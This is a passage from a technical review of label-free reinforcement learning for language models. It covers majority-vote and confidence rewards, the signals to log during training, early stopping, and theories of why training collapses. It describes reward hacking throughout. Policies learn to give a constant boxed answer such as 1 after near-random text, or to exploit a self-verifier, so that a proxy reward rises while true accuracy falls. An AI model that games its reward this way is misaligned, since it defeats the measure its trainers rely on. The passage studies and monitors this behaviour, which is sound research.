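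The second baseline is the untrained model's majority vote, with the same number of samples per question as in the final evaluation. If the trained policy's single answers are only as accurate as that vote, it has probably gained little new ability. It may still be useful, because it reaches in one attempt the accuracy that used to take 32. To test for new ability, the trainer should also compare the trained policy's majority vote with the untrained model's.

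The random-reward run needs the most computing time, because it repeats the training. It has to start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, clipping and number of steps, because the OLMo-2 result shows that even a little further training can change the outcome. Only the gain above this run is evidence that the votes or confidence scores carried useful information. Several random-reward runs are better than one, since a single run can do well by chance.

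The choice of test set also matters. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and *Checking the Checkers* warns that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. Replicating results on a second model family is another useful check, since much of the literature depends on Qwen models.

### What to log during training

The example with eight rollouts shows why a trainer should log more than one measure of correctness. Suppose the wrong answer, 12, gradually replaces the correct one, 7, until every rollout gives 12.

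| Votes | Proxy reward | True accuracy | Label accuracy | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ×4, 7 ×2, 3, 9 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 2 of 8 |
| 12 ×7, 7 ×1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| 12 ×8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 8 |

Label accuracy is 0 throughout because the vote is wrong from the start, so it doesn't show that the wrong answer is becoming more common. Reward accuracy does fall. It is always 100% when the vote is correct, and when the vote is wrong it is the share of rollouts that give neither the winning answer nor the correct one. He and colleagues' formula defines it this way, but their example wrongly counts a correct minority answer with a reward of 0 as correctly rewarded.

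The proxy reward also equals true accuracy on every question with a correct vote. The gap between the two therefore comes only from the wrong votes. If $m_i$ is the share of rollouts that give the winning answer to question $i$, $c_i$ is the share that give the correct one, and $M$ is the number of questions, then

$$\text{proxy reward} - \text{true accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\ \text{vote wrong}} (m_i - c_i)$$

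He and colleagues correctly treat a growing gap as the sign of reward hacking, but this does not by itself mean collapse. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME example, the vote was right on 37% of questions and reward accuracy was 92%. If the policy became unanimous on every question without any vote changing, reward accuracy would fall to 37% and the gap would widen to 63 points. True accuracy would still rise to 37%, because the votes were so scattered at the start.

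The same ambiguity appeared in a real run, in which He and colleagues had models verify their own Countdown solutions. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the policy tried to exploit the verifier, and then recovered to above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. An alarm based only on reward accuracy would have stopped a run that was working. True accuracy defines collapse, and the other signals are mainly useful for deciding when to check it and diagnosing what has gone wrong.

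| Signal | Needs labels? | While accuracy is rising | During collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | No | Rises, and may level off close to its maximum | Stays high or jumps |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Yes | Rises, then levels off | Falls and does not recover |
| Label accuracy and reward accuracy | Yes | Label accuracy holds or rises; reward accuracy may dip | Both fall |
| KL divergence from the starting model | No | Grows gradually | Can jump |
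| Entropy | No | Falls, often faster than with labels | Close to zero, or rises sharply if the text becomes incoherent |
| Response length | No | Changes gradually | Shrinks to a few tokens or fills with repetition under some rewards; may hardly change under others |
| Share of questions with the same final answer | No | Stays near its value before training | Approaches 100% if the policy settles on one answer |

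Entropy is the signal most likely to mislead, because it can fall or rise when a run goes wrong. In the study by He and colleagues, it fell faster under majority vote than under labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, it shot up, which a trainer watching only for values close to zero would miss. The policy had become certain to box the answer 1, but the words it wrote before the box were almost arbitrary, and they dominated the average over tokens. A sharp move in either direction is a reason to read some outputs.

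KL divergence has no universal danger level. He et al. measured 0.057 after 600 steps in a stable run on 32 questions, and only about twice as much in a run on 512 questions that ended in reward hacking. A value is best judged against the same run's earlier trend or a labelled run under the same settings. Shafayat et al. estimated the divergence from the sampled text as $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the text divided by the policy's. The estimate is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. Logging it in a run without a KL penalty requires keeping a copy of the starting model and scoring the rollouts with it.

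The most direct test for the constant-answer exploit is the share of questions that get the same final answer, which takes very little compute to measure. The trainer takes the model's most common answer to each question, counts how many questions share each answer, and records the largest share. A single batch is too small for this test. If the correct answer to 4% of the questions is 1, about one in forty batches of 16 questions will contain three or more of them by chance. Pooling several hundred questions avoids such false alarms, and the share before training serves as the baseline.

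Even the variety of answers across questions does not reveal a policy that has settled on a different wrong answer for each question. Its answers are as varied as those of a policy that solves every problem, its proxy reward is as high, and its entropy can be as low. Agreement and confidence statistics cannot reliably distinguish the two policies, so monitoring requires at least some labels even when the reward uses none.

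A workable routine is to log the label-free signals at every step and, at a fixed interval, save the policy's weights and test it on the labelled sample. If a label-free signal jumps, the trainer runs the labelled test at once and reads the policy's responses to a few unrelated questions. The interval has to suit the training settings, because a test every 50 steps is frequent enough for a run that peaks at step 500 but comes too late for one that fails within 20 steps.

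### Early stopping

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO as a labelled validation set and stopped the majority-vote run where accuracy on that set was highest. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out sets, so any of them could have been used to choose when to stop. But all of these sets contain mathematics problems, so the results don't show whether performance on science questions or writing would peak at the same time.

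One per cent of DAPO is about 170 questions. If the policy answers each of them once and gets 35% right, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. Much of that error comes from which questions were sampled, and it cancels out when the trainer compares checkpoints on the same questions. Sampling several answers per question reduces most of the remaining error. A sample of this size will clearly show a sudden collapse, but it can miss a slow decline of a point or two, such as the start of the gradual degradation that He and colleagues observed under majority vote.

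A trainer cannot recognise a peak when it happens, because accuracy also dips in healthy runs. The trainer should continue for a while after the best result so far and, if accuracy does not recover, return to the weights saved at that best result. The final score should come from labelled questions that were not used to choose those weights, since the highest of many noisy measurements is biased upwards.

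Early stopping saves the policy at its peak but cannot raise that peak or make it last longer. In the DAPO run, it would have saved a policy with about 75% of the labelled run's final performance, before most of the planned training had been done. Restarting from the saved weights with the same reward would probably lead to the same decline, because neither the votes nor the incentive to agree would have changed. The 170 labels might help more as part of the reward, but a question that the policy trains on can no longer serve as a held-out check.

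## Why training collapses

Label-free training strengthens whatever answer the policy already prefers. For a single question, this process can be worked out exactly, and it explains part of the early gain. It does not explain why a policy ends up answering 1 to every question, because that requires training on some questions to change the answers to others.

### One question on its own

He and colleagues begin with one question, the majority-vote reward and the objective with a KL penalty. Let $p$ be the probability that a response ends in the majority answer. The known solution for this objective multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$:

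$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The trainer then takes a new vote, the same answer wins by a wider margin, and the step repeats. With $\beta=1$, each step multiplies that answer's odds by about 2.72. If its probability starts at 0.40, it rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether or not the answer is right.

Their theorem states that $p$ converges to 1 and that $1-p$ shrinks geometrically, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. The final policy produces only responses that end in the first majority answer. The relative probabilities of those responses are the same as before training, so the reasoning should read much as it did then.

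The stated rate holds only if every update reaches the best policy for the current reward, but real updates go only part of the way. If each one covers a tenth of the distance, the values in the same example become 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, and the doubt eventually shrinks by 6% per step instead of 63%. The speed then depends more on the size of the updates than on $\beta$.

Partial steps need a further assumption. In the main statement, He and colleagues assume only that $p$ rises at every step, but $p$ could keep rising and still level off at 0.8. Their proof therefore also assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. This is doubtful late in an ordinary run, because once the majority answer has 95% of the probability, two thirds of groups of eight rollouts are unanimous and contribute nothing to a GRPO update. The policy would probably still approach certainty,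 but more slowly than the theorem states.

The theorem also measures the KL penalty from the current policy, whereas the training objective measures it from the starting model. If the penalty were measured from the starting model with $\beta=1$, the example would stop at 0.64. At the more typical $\beta$ of 0.04, the penalty is too weak for this difference to matter.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that the same answer wins every vote. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and gives one of them 60% of the time. In groups of eight rollouts, with ties broken at random, the other answer wins the vote about 29% of the time. Updates still favour the preferred answer on average, but individual updates often favour the other one.

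He and colleagues checked the theorem on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one alone with 1,024 rollouts per step. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of the rollouts rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. Between steps 20 and 50, the share of rollouts giving other answers shrank by roughly 8% to 12% per step, which fits geometric convergence with partial updates. But the check covers the easiest case, because a vote among 1,024 rollouts is far more stable than a vote among the eight they used by default.

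The proof for the confidence rewards is only a sketch, and it requires a more probable response to earn a higher reward. Sequence probability meets this condition, but average log-probability does not when responses differ in length, as the earlier comparison of a bare guess with a padded solution showed. The argument therefore covers average log-probability only among responses of the same length, and it does not cover repetition collapse.

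### How sharpening can raise accuracy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process *sharpening*. They define it as tilting a model towards responses with a high self-reward, which is a score computed from the starting model alone. Their main example is the log-probability of the whole response. Under the same KL penalty, the best policy then satisfies

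$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. With $\beta=1$ this squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

Sharpening can raise accuracy even though it cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the difficulty of search. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. A model may therefore assign a correct solution a relatively high probability and still seldom produce it. To test this, they sampled 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at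 each position. For Phi3.5-Mini on MATH, correct responses were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones.

The answer a run sharpens towards depends on what the reward scores. Suppose a policy can reach the right answer, 7, in a hundred wordings with a probability of 0.5% each, and a wrong answer, 12, in a single wording with a probability of 3%. The answer 7 has a total probability of 50%, so a reward based on majority vote would reinforce it. But the most probable single response ends in 12, so a reward based on sequence probability would reinforce the wrong answer.

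This also helps explain the exceptions in He and colleagues' experiment, where training on each of 25 problems separately changed whether the greedy answer was correct in only 3 cases. The reward was the average log-probability, so training pushed the model toward the highest-scoring of eight rollouts, which can differ from the greedy answer. On the two problems where the greedy answer went from wrong to right, the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct during training. On the one where it went from right to wrong, the highest-scoring rollout alternated between correct and incorrect. The experiment supports the view that training mostly amplifies existing preferences, though 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate of such changes from about 3% to 31%.

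In Huang and colleagues' theory, the reward always comes from the starting model, so each question's target stays fixed as the response that model rated highest. Most label-free runs instead recompute the reward from the current policy, so training on one question can change the next vote on another.

### What sharpening leaves unexplained

If each question sharpened separately, accuracy on the training questions would end at the initial label accuracy. For example, if the policy's single answers to 100 questions are right 40% of the time and its majority vote is right on 55, sharpening alone would raise accuracy to 55% and keep it there. For accuracy to fall below 40%, at least 16 of the 55 correct votes would have to become wrong. Chance can change a few close votes in either direction, but nothing in sharpening would make so many correct votes wrong.

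Sharpening alone can lower accuracy when the initial votes are right less often than single answers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero as the policy lost its occasional correct answers. This can happen even if training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others.

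Sharpening the answers to each question separately does not explain the DAPO collapses. It would leave the answers to unseen questions unchanged, but accuracy on the held-out competition problems first rose and then fell. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, the decline began before the policy had trained on any question twice. One update per question is very unlikely to have made the policy certain of its answers to thousands of questions separately, so most of the change must have come from parameters that affect the answers to many questions at once.

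The collapsed responses also don't match the end state the theorem predicts. A policy that only reweighted its old responses would still write ordinary solutions before its most likely answer. Shafayat and colleagues instead found nearly random tokens followed by a boxed 1, which the starting model would almost never have written.

One of He and colleagues' own checks also suggests that accuracy can collapse without the votes changing during training. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards by majority vote over those rollouts, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three held-out test sets dropped to zero. They present this as evidence that training can reach the best policy for a fixed reward. But that policy is derived separately for each question, so it doesn't explain why the model lost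 the ability to solve other questions. Updating so often on stale rollouts may have caused much of the damage, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary runs.

### The constant answer as an optimum

Shafayat and colleagues give the simplest explanation, which is that the vote rewards only consistency, so giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy. This is correct but doesn't show that training will reach that policy. Consider 100 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A policy earns the full reward if it always gives the same answer each time it sees a particular question, and there are $1000^{100}$ such policies. Only 1,000 of them give the same answer to all 100 questions, and one is right on every question. Since all these policies earn the same reward, the reward alone cannot explain why a run ends with one answer for every question.

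With a KL penalty, giving the same answer to every question is slightly worse than optimal. Suppose the starting model answers a question with 1 in 1% of samples and with its most common answer in 40%. Always answering 1 then gives a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6, while always giving the most common answer gives about 0.9. At the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.0046 and 0.0009. The objective is therefore slightly higher when the model gives the most common answer to each question, but the difference is far too small to steer a run whose rewards are 0 or 1.

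Shafayat and colleagues expect training to end at a constant answer, especially when that is easier to learn than the task, so we need to explain why it is easier. In He and colleagues' runs on 32 questions, the policy's answers to each question became nearly unanimous without collapsing to a constant answer, although a constant answer would have earned just as much reward.

### A push shared by all questions

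*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the model comes to give the same answer to every question because all questions share its parameters. Every question updates a parameter that moves all answers in the same direction, such as a general preference for one number, while a parameter that affects one question is updated only when that question comes up. The general preference can therefore become stronger than the question-specific ones.

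The theory reduces each question to a choice between two answers, say yes and no. Let $p$ be the probability of yes and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its *logit*, which is positive when the policy leans towards yes. The trainer samples three rollouts and rewards those in the majority. Under GRPO, a unanimous group has no effect. A group with two yeses raises the logit by a fixed amount, and a group with two noes lowers it by the same amount. These groups occur with probabilities $3p^2(1-p)$ and $3p(1-p)^2$. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the average push on the logit, which Ding calls the drift, is proportional to

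$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Ding gets exactly this expression from REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that uses the raw reward as the advantage. The drift is zero at $p=0.5$, where the two answers are equally likely. It grows as the policy favors one answer more strongly, peaks at $p\approx0.79$, and then shrinks as the rollouts become unanimous.

Training collapses because of the part of this curve where the drift grows with the logit. Suppose one question has a logit of 0.5, which means 62% yes, and another has a logit of −0.5. Their drifts, about +0.058 and −0.058, cancel in any parameter they share. If random sampling happens to raise both logits by 0.1, the drift on the first question grows to 0.067, while the drift on the second weakens to −0.047. The sum is about +0.02, so the shared parameter moves further towards yes, which raises both logits again.

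For confident questions, the effect reverses. Starting from logits of 2 and −2, the same shift changes the drifts to about 0.076 and −0.084. Their sum is negative, which pushes the shared parameter back. The effect changes direction where the drift is largest in magnitude, at logits of $\pm\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx\pm1.32$. Ding calls the range between these logits, where $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79, the unstable window.

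Ordinary sharpening eventually carries every question out of this window, so the shared push has a limited time to grow. The number of questions determines how long that is. For $N$ questions, Ding writes the logit of question $i$ as

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, $v$ is shared by all of them, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared part acts on each answer. An average step moves $u_i$ at a rate proportional to $F(z_i)/N$, because the trainer visits each question less often in a larger set. The shared part moves every logit at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2$ times the average drift, whatever the size of the set. The coupling enters twice because it scales both the update to $v$ and the effect of $v$ on the answer.

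Suppose half the questions start at a logit of $a$ and half at $-a$. Dividing the growth rate of a small common shift by the rate of sharpening, and adding up until the questions leave the window, gives the total growth on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,\ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}$$

Here $F_{\max}\approx0.096$ is the drift at the edge of the window. In simulations, collapse became likely once $\Lambda$ passed about 2.6, which corresponds to a thirteenfold growth of the shift. The critical number of questions is therefore

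$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln[F_{\max}/F(a)]}$$

With an initial logit of 0.5, the logarithm is 0.514. The table gives the resulting threshold for two illustrative couplings and also includes a more confident starting model.

| Initial preference | Coupling 0.1 | Coupling 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% for the preferred answer (logit 0.5) | about 506 questions | about 126 questions |
| 73% for the preferred answer (logit 1.0) | about 4,530 questions | about 1,130 questions |

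Doubling the coupling cuts the threshold to a quarter. A modest increase in initial confidence raises the threshold ninefold, because the questions start closer to the edge of the window. The threshold in the first row is close to the sizes at which He and colleagues saw runs change from stable to unstable, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding did not measure the coupling in any large language model.

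Shared parameters can also protect a run from collapse. If sharpening one question makes the policy more confident in its existing answers to the others, all of them leave the unstable window sooner. Ding adds this protective coupling with strength $\mu$, which changes the threshold to $1/(\lambda^2G/2.6-\mu^2)$, where $G$ is the logarithm above. At $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial logit of 0.5, setting $\mu=0.03$ raises the threshold from about 506 questions to about 930. If $\mu$ is above roughly 0.044, no number of questions should cause this kind of collapse.

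### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding simulated this two-answer model with sampled rollouts, real votes and random batches. At the start, the policy preferred the right answer on 80% of questions, and it preferred yes as often as no. At a coupling of 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, half the runs collapsed with a set of about 536 questions, close to the calculated threshold. With smaller sets, the reward rose and the preferred answers stayed mostly right. With larger sets, the reward reached 0.999 while the share of right answers fell to 50%, because the policy converged on the same answer for every question.

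The threshold also moved as expected when Ding changed the settings. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60, while increasing the batch size sixteenfold only about doubled it. GRPO and REINFORCE gave nearly the same threshold. Larger groups of rollouts raised it, and with 16 rollouts it reached 1,557 questions. When all questions started outside the unstable window, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long.

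Near the threshold, runs with identical settings ended differently because of sampling noise within about the first 100 passes through the data, before the answers had settled. If language models behave similarly, one healthy run is weak evidence that the next run with the same settings will be healthy.

These simulations only test whether the formula correctly summarises the model behind it. To test whether neural networks resemble the model, Ding trained a small two-layer Transformer on lists of six digits. The right answer is yes if the first three digits have the larger sum and no if the last three do. Ding trained the network briefly with labels, then with the majority-vote reward alone. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of its training questions had the same answer at the end.

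In one configuration, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more. In collapsing runs, accuracy on new lists fell from 82% to 50%. Sampling at a higher temperature makes the starting policy less certain, and it led to more collapses, as the theory implies.

Ding then altered the network so that swapping the two halves of a list always reversed its answer. This removed any general preference for yes or no, and none of 168 runs collapsed. The design partly guarantees that result, because such a network cannot answer yes to both a list and its swapped version. In a more informative test, Ding added back a preference shared across questions. When that preference responded to training at least as strongly as a question's own logit, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

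The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured the couplings in each network before label-free training began and used them to predict which combinations of settings and training-set size would mostly collapse. The best method was right for 71% of the combinations, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. It ranked the runs by risk fairly well but predicted that 46% would collapse, when 71% did. One network started with almost no questions in the unstable window, so the theory implied almost no risk, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

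Part of the problem is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the question-specific effect of an update, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the data. A network also has more than one shared direction. When Ding discouraged the network from giving the same answer to every question, it settled on an arbitrary rule that produced balanced answers but was no more accurate than chance. Measuring the couplings before a run may help compare risks, but a low value doesn't mean the run is safe.

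### How far the explanation carries over to language models

Ding's theory comes from a recent single-author preprint, and its experiments include no pretrained language model. The theory also leaves out the reasoning text, so it might explain why a policy with intact reasoning gives 0 as its boxed answer to unrelated science questions, but it doesn't explain why the text before a boxed 1 turns into random words. That may happen simply because the vote ignores this text.

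Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support from language models in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained models on 7,500 MATH problems and counted the distinct final answers in each batch. Under majority voting, the count dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches and from one batch to the next. A shared preference would produce this convergence, but other causes could too.

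Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to the tokens of the final answer. These tokens determine the vote, and the update then directly raises the probability of whichever ones won, regardless of the question. Ding's shared direction could, for example, be a general preference for the token "1". When Ye and colleagues applied the update only to the reasoning and formatting, excluding the tokens inside the box, training remained stable on all three models they tried. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward based on how common each answer was, so a comparison with plain majority voting doesn't isolate the effect of excluding the tokens.

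Their result still helps narrow down the cause. The reasoning tokens still received updates, so the policy could in principle have learned to steer its reasoning towards a constant answer, but it did not during these runs. Ding's proposed next step, which has yet to be done, is to measure the couplings in a small pretrained model and check whether they predict how many questions it can train on before it collapses.

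## Choosing the model and the training problems

The starting model, the number of training questions and their difficulty each affect how long a label-free run improves before it collapses. With some combinations, researchers saw no collapse within their training budget.

### The number of questions

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random samples of 32 to 16,384 questions from DAPO. Every run took 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so runs on smaller samples repeated each question far more often.

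| Training questions | Passes through the data | Outcome after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward hacking |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. Runs on 32 questions never collapsed, and runs on 512 always did.

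Repetition alone does not cause the collapse. One policy trained on each of its 32 questions 600 times, and its sampled answers to each question soon became unanimous, but its true reward stayed high and it kept its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC. He et al. suggest that a small set causes localised overfitting, in which the model memorises a few isolated answers and its general behaviour hardly changes, whereas a large set forces changes that affect every question.

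Their evidence is that the KL divergence from the starting model was only about half as large on 32 questions as on 512. This is weak support because they computed the divergence on the training questions, while the hypothesis is about how far the policy moved on other questions. Under Ding's theory, a size threshold could also exist because a preference shared by all questions has less time to grow when the set is small.

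The boundary between 128 and 512 questions was observed in one small general-purpose model with a budget of 600 steps. Models specialised in mathematics have trained safely on more questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten passes, or about 570 steps, on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and it matched or beat a model trained with labels on held-out competitions. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems gave mixed results.

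He and colleagues also compared four mathematics datasets of about 8,000 to 56,000 questions and saw reward hacking on the two largest. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dataset size, because each run made one pass through its data, so runs on larger datasets had more time to collapse. At 64 questions per step, the run on the smallest dataset lasted about 125 steps and the run on the largest lasted about 875.

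### Thirty-two questions with wrong votes

A small set could still do damage if most of its pseudo-labels were wrong. To test this, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO question from the untrained model. They kept questions on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, and trained on 32 of them. During training, each pseudo-label was the most common answer among only eight rollouts, so one or two of the 32 were occasionally right in the first steps, but none were right after 100 steps.

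The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose even as it became steadily more unanimous in its wrong answers to the training questions. Almost every reward on those questions favoured a wrong answer, so the gain cannot have come from learning their solutions. It may have come from better formatting or from more consistent answers to other questions. The experiment did not include a random-reward run on the same 32 questions, so it cannot show how much the votes contributed. It is stronger evidence that training on a small set of wrong votes does little harm to performance on other questions than that wrong votes teach the model anything.

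The policy stopped answering any of the 32 training questions correctly, though it had occasionally done so before. This loss is serious when the same questions are also used as the test, but matters little when they are used only for training.

### Test-time training

Test-time training often fits the size limit because many test sets are small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, using all 40 at every step. The proxy reward and the true reward both rose and levelled off. Accuracy improved on AMC and on AIME 2024, which the policy had not trained on. In a run on DAPO with the same number of questions per step, performance rose and then fell.

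Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. For nearly every question, the trained policy gave the same response in every rollout, but accuracy remained high. They conjecture that training stops by itself once the rollouts agree on all 30 questions, because the reward then no longer changes the policy. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so the reward keeps pushing the policy towards agreement until it finds a single answer it can give to every question.

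The setup is also safer for two practical reasons. The trainer can discard the weights once the policy has answered the test, so any damage to other abilities does not last. The trainer also knows the number of questions in advance, and can tell whether it is close to the dataset sizes at which other runs collapsed.

None of this keeps the test score from falling. If the policy's most common answer to a question is wrong, training usually makes that answer permanent, as it did on AIME 2025 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Test-time training is the safest use of a majority-vote reward in the sense that the policy is unlikely to end up giving the same answer to every question. It is a reasonable way to improve accuracy only when the majority answer is right more often than a single sampled answer.

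Training gives a modest gain over taking a majority vote. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes before and after training and found a larger improvement on larger test sets. More questions probably give the policy more chances to apply what it learns on one question to another, but they also bring the set closer to the sizes at which training may collapse.

Training takes much more compute than voting. Voting on 30 questions with 32 samples each takes 960 responses, while 100 training steps with 960 rollouts each take 96,000, plus the updates. Voting seems the better starting point for questions that someone will ask only once. Training makes more sense if the policy will later answer many similar questions with one attempt at each.

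### The easiest third of DAPO

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard questions cause earlier collapse, because a policy that cannot solve a question can become consistent more easily than it can become correct. Results on MATH-12K, which is easier than DAPO, had suggested this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also collapsed noticeably on MATH-12K, but only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps, much later than on DAPO.

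To test the idea, they sampled 32 responses to every DAPO question from the untrained model and selected the easiest third, about 5,800 questions, in two ways. One subset contained the questions with the highest pass rate (the share of correct responses), which can be measured only with a label for every question. The other was selected without labels and contained the questions on which the largest share of responses gave the most common answer.

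Neither subset led to reward hacking over three passes, or about 1,090 steps. Performance was comparable to that of labelled training on all of DAPO. The KL divergence stayed slightly above that of a labelled run but far below that of the majority-vote run on the full dataset, and entropy did not rise sharply. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on the same two subsets, even though the 7B model had selected them, so a trainer may be able to choose the questions with a smaller model than the one to be trained.

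The proxy reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues infer that the policy then had little learning signal left to push it towards an exploit, but they accept that it could still collapse with more training. The easy subset would then delay collapse by slowing learning, as well as by making more of the votes correct. A run on a random third of the questions would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having fewer questions. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because He and colleagues saw hacking on sets less than half as large.

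Only the vote-frequency filter is useful for training without labels, because someone who has labels for all 17,000 questions can use them as the reward. But this filter keeps questions on which the model's responses agree, including those it consistently gets wrong. If 28 of 32 responses to a question give the answer 12 and the correct answer is 7, the question has a high vote frequency and a low pass rate. He and colleagues found enough such questions in DAPO to build their set of 32 wrong votes. Shafayat and colleagues' result suggests that such questions were too rare in the third with the highest agreement to spoil the run. There could be many more with a weaker model, or in a subject where the model shares a common misconception.

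The filter also takes compute. Sampling 32 responses to every question in DAPO produces as many responses as the three passes of training on a third of the questions, though it doesn't require updating the model.

### Model family and training stage

He et al. trained 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families on DAPO with the majority-vote reward. Their main comparison covers four stages of training, using 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

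| Stage of the starting model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| General base model | Reward accuracy close to zero by step 200 | Collapses by step 40, earlier than the others |
| Base model with extra mathematics | Stable, with a proxy reward between 0.3 and 0.6 | Collapses after the general base model |
| Fine-tuned on example solutions | Stable, with reward accuracy above 0.8 | Improves at first, then collapses |
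| Instruction-tuned | Proxy reward reaches 1.0 by step 180 | Collapses last |

Every Llama model collapsed, while two of the four Qwen models did not. Instruction tuning delayed Llama's collapse more than any other training stage, but the instruction-tuned Qwen model reached full agreement about as soon as the base Qwen model. Additional training on mathematics or worked solutions helped in both families.

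The comparison between the two families may favour Qwen, because He and colleagues tuned the training settings on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and then used them for all the models. DeepSeek built the fine-tuned Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, so its stability could come from the mathematics training, the fine-tuning or both.

Larger models collapsed sooner in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B Llama model with extra mathematics training outlasted its 8B counterpart by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that larger models fit wrong pseudo-labels more easily. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a bigger model will be more robust. The newer Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5.

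Instruction tuning mattered more when the model judged its own answers. In the Countdown experiment, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. Following instructions well probably helps a model judge answers, but it doesn't necessarily help with voting.

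### Maths, science and graph tasks

Rahman and colleagues extended the comparison of Qwen and Llama to other subjects. They used mathematics problems, science questions from physics, chemistry and biology, and graph tasks, which are algorithmic puzzles that seldom appear in training text. For each model, they kept only questions that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This filter requires labels, so even their label-free runs used a more favourable set of questions than a trainer without labels could select.

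With 1,024 questions, the majority-vote reward produced a lasting improvement only in the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while but collapsed after about 500 steps, and by the end it reasoned soundly but then boxed 0 as its answer. The self-certainty reward failed for every model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics under both rewards, even though the reward it received kept rising.

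The most informative runs on graph tasks used corrupted labels. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the labels on 2,048 questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer among 96 responses. These labels resemble wrong majority votes that never change. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. On graph tasks, they deteriorated once half the labels were wrong, as Llama did on mathematics and science. Qwen models were therefore robust only in the subjects they had been trained on extensively, which supports Rahman and colleagues' view that the difference between Qwen and Llama comes mainly from what the models learned before reinforcement learning.

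The models also differed in how quickly their reward rose when trained on just eight questions with correct labels. On mathematics, the *saturation step*, the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum, was 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 55 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. By those steps, Qwen had gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500 and Llama had gained 10.8. On graph tasks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B saturated at step 150 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at step 29. A reward that rises very fast can mean that the model is memorising answers.

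### Reasoning faithfulness

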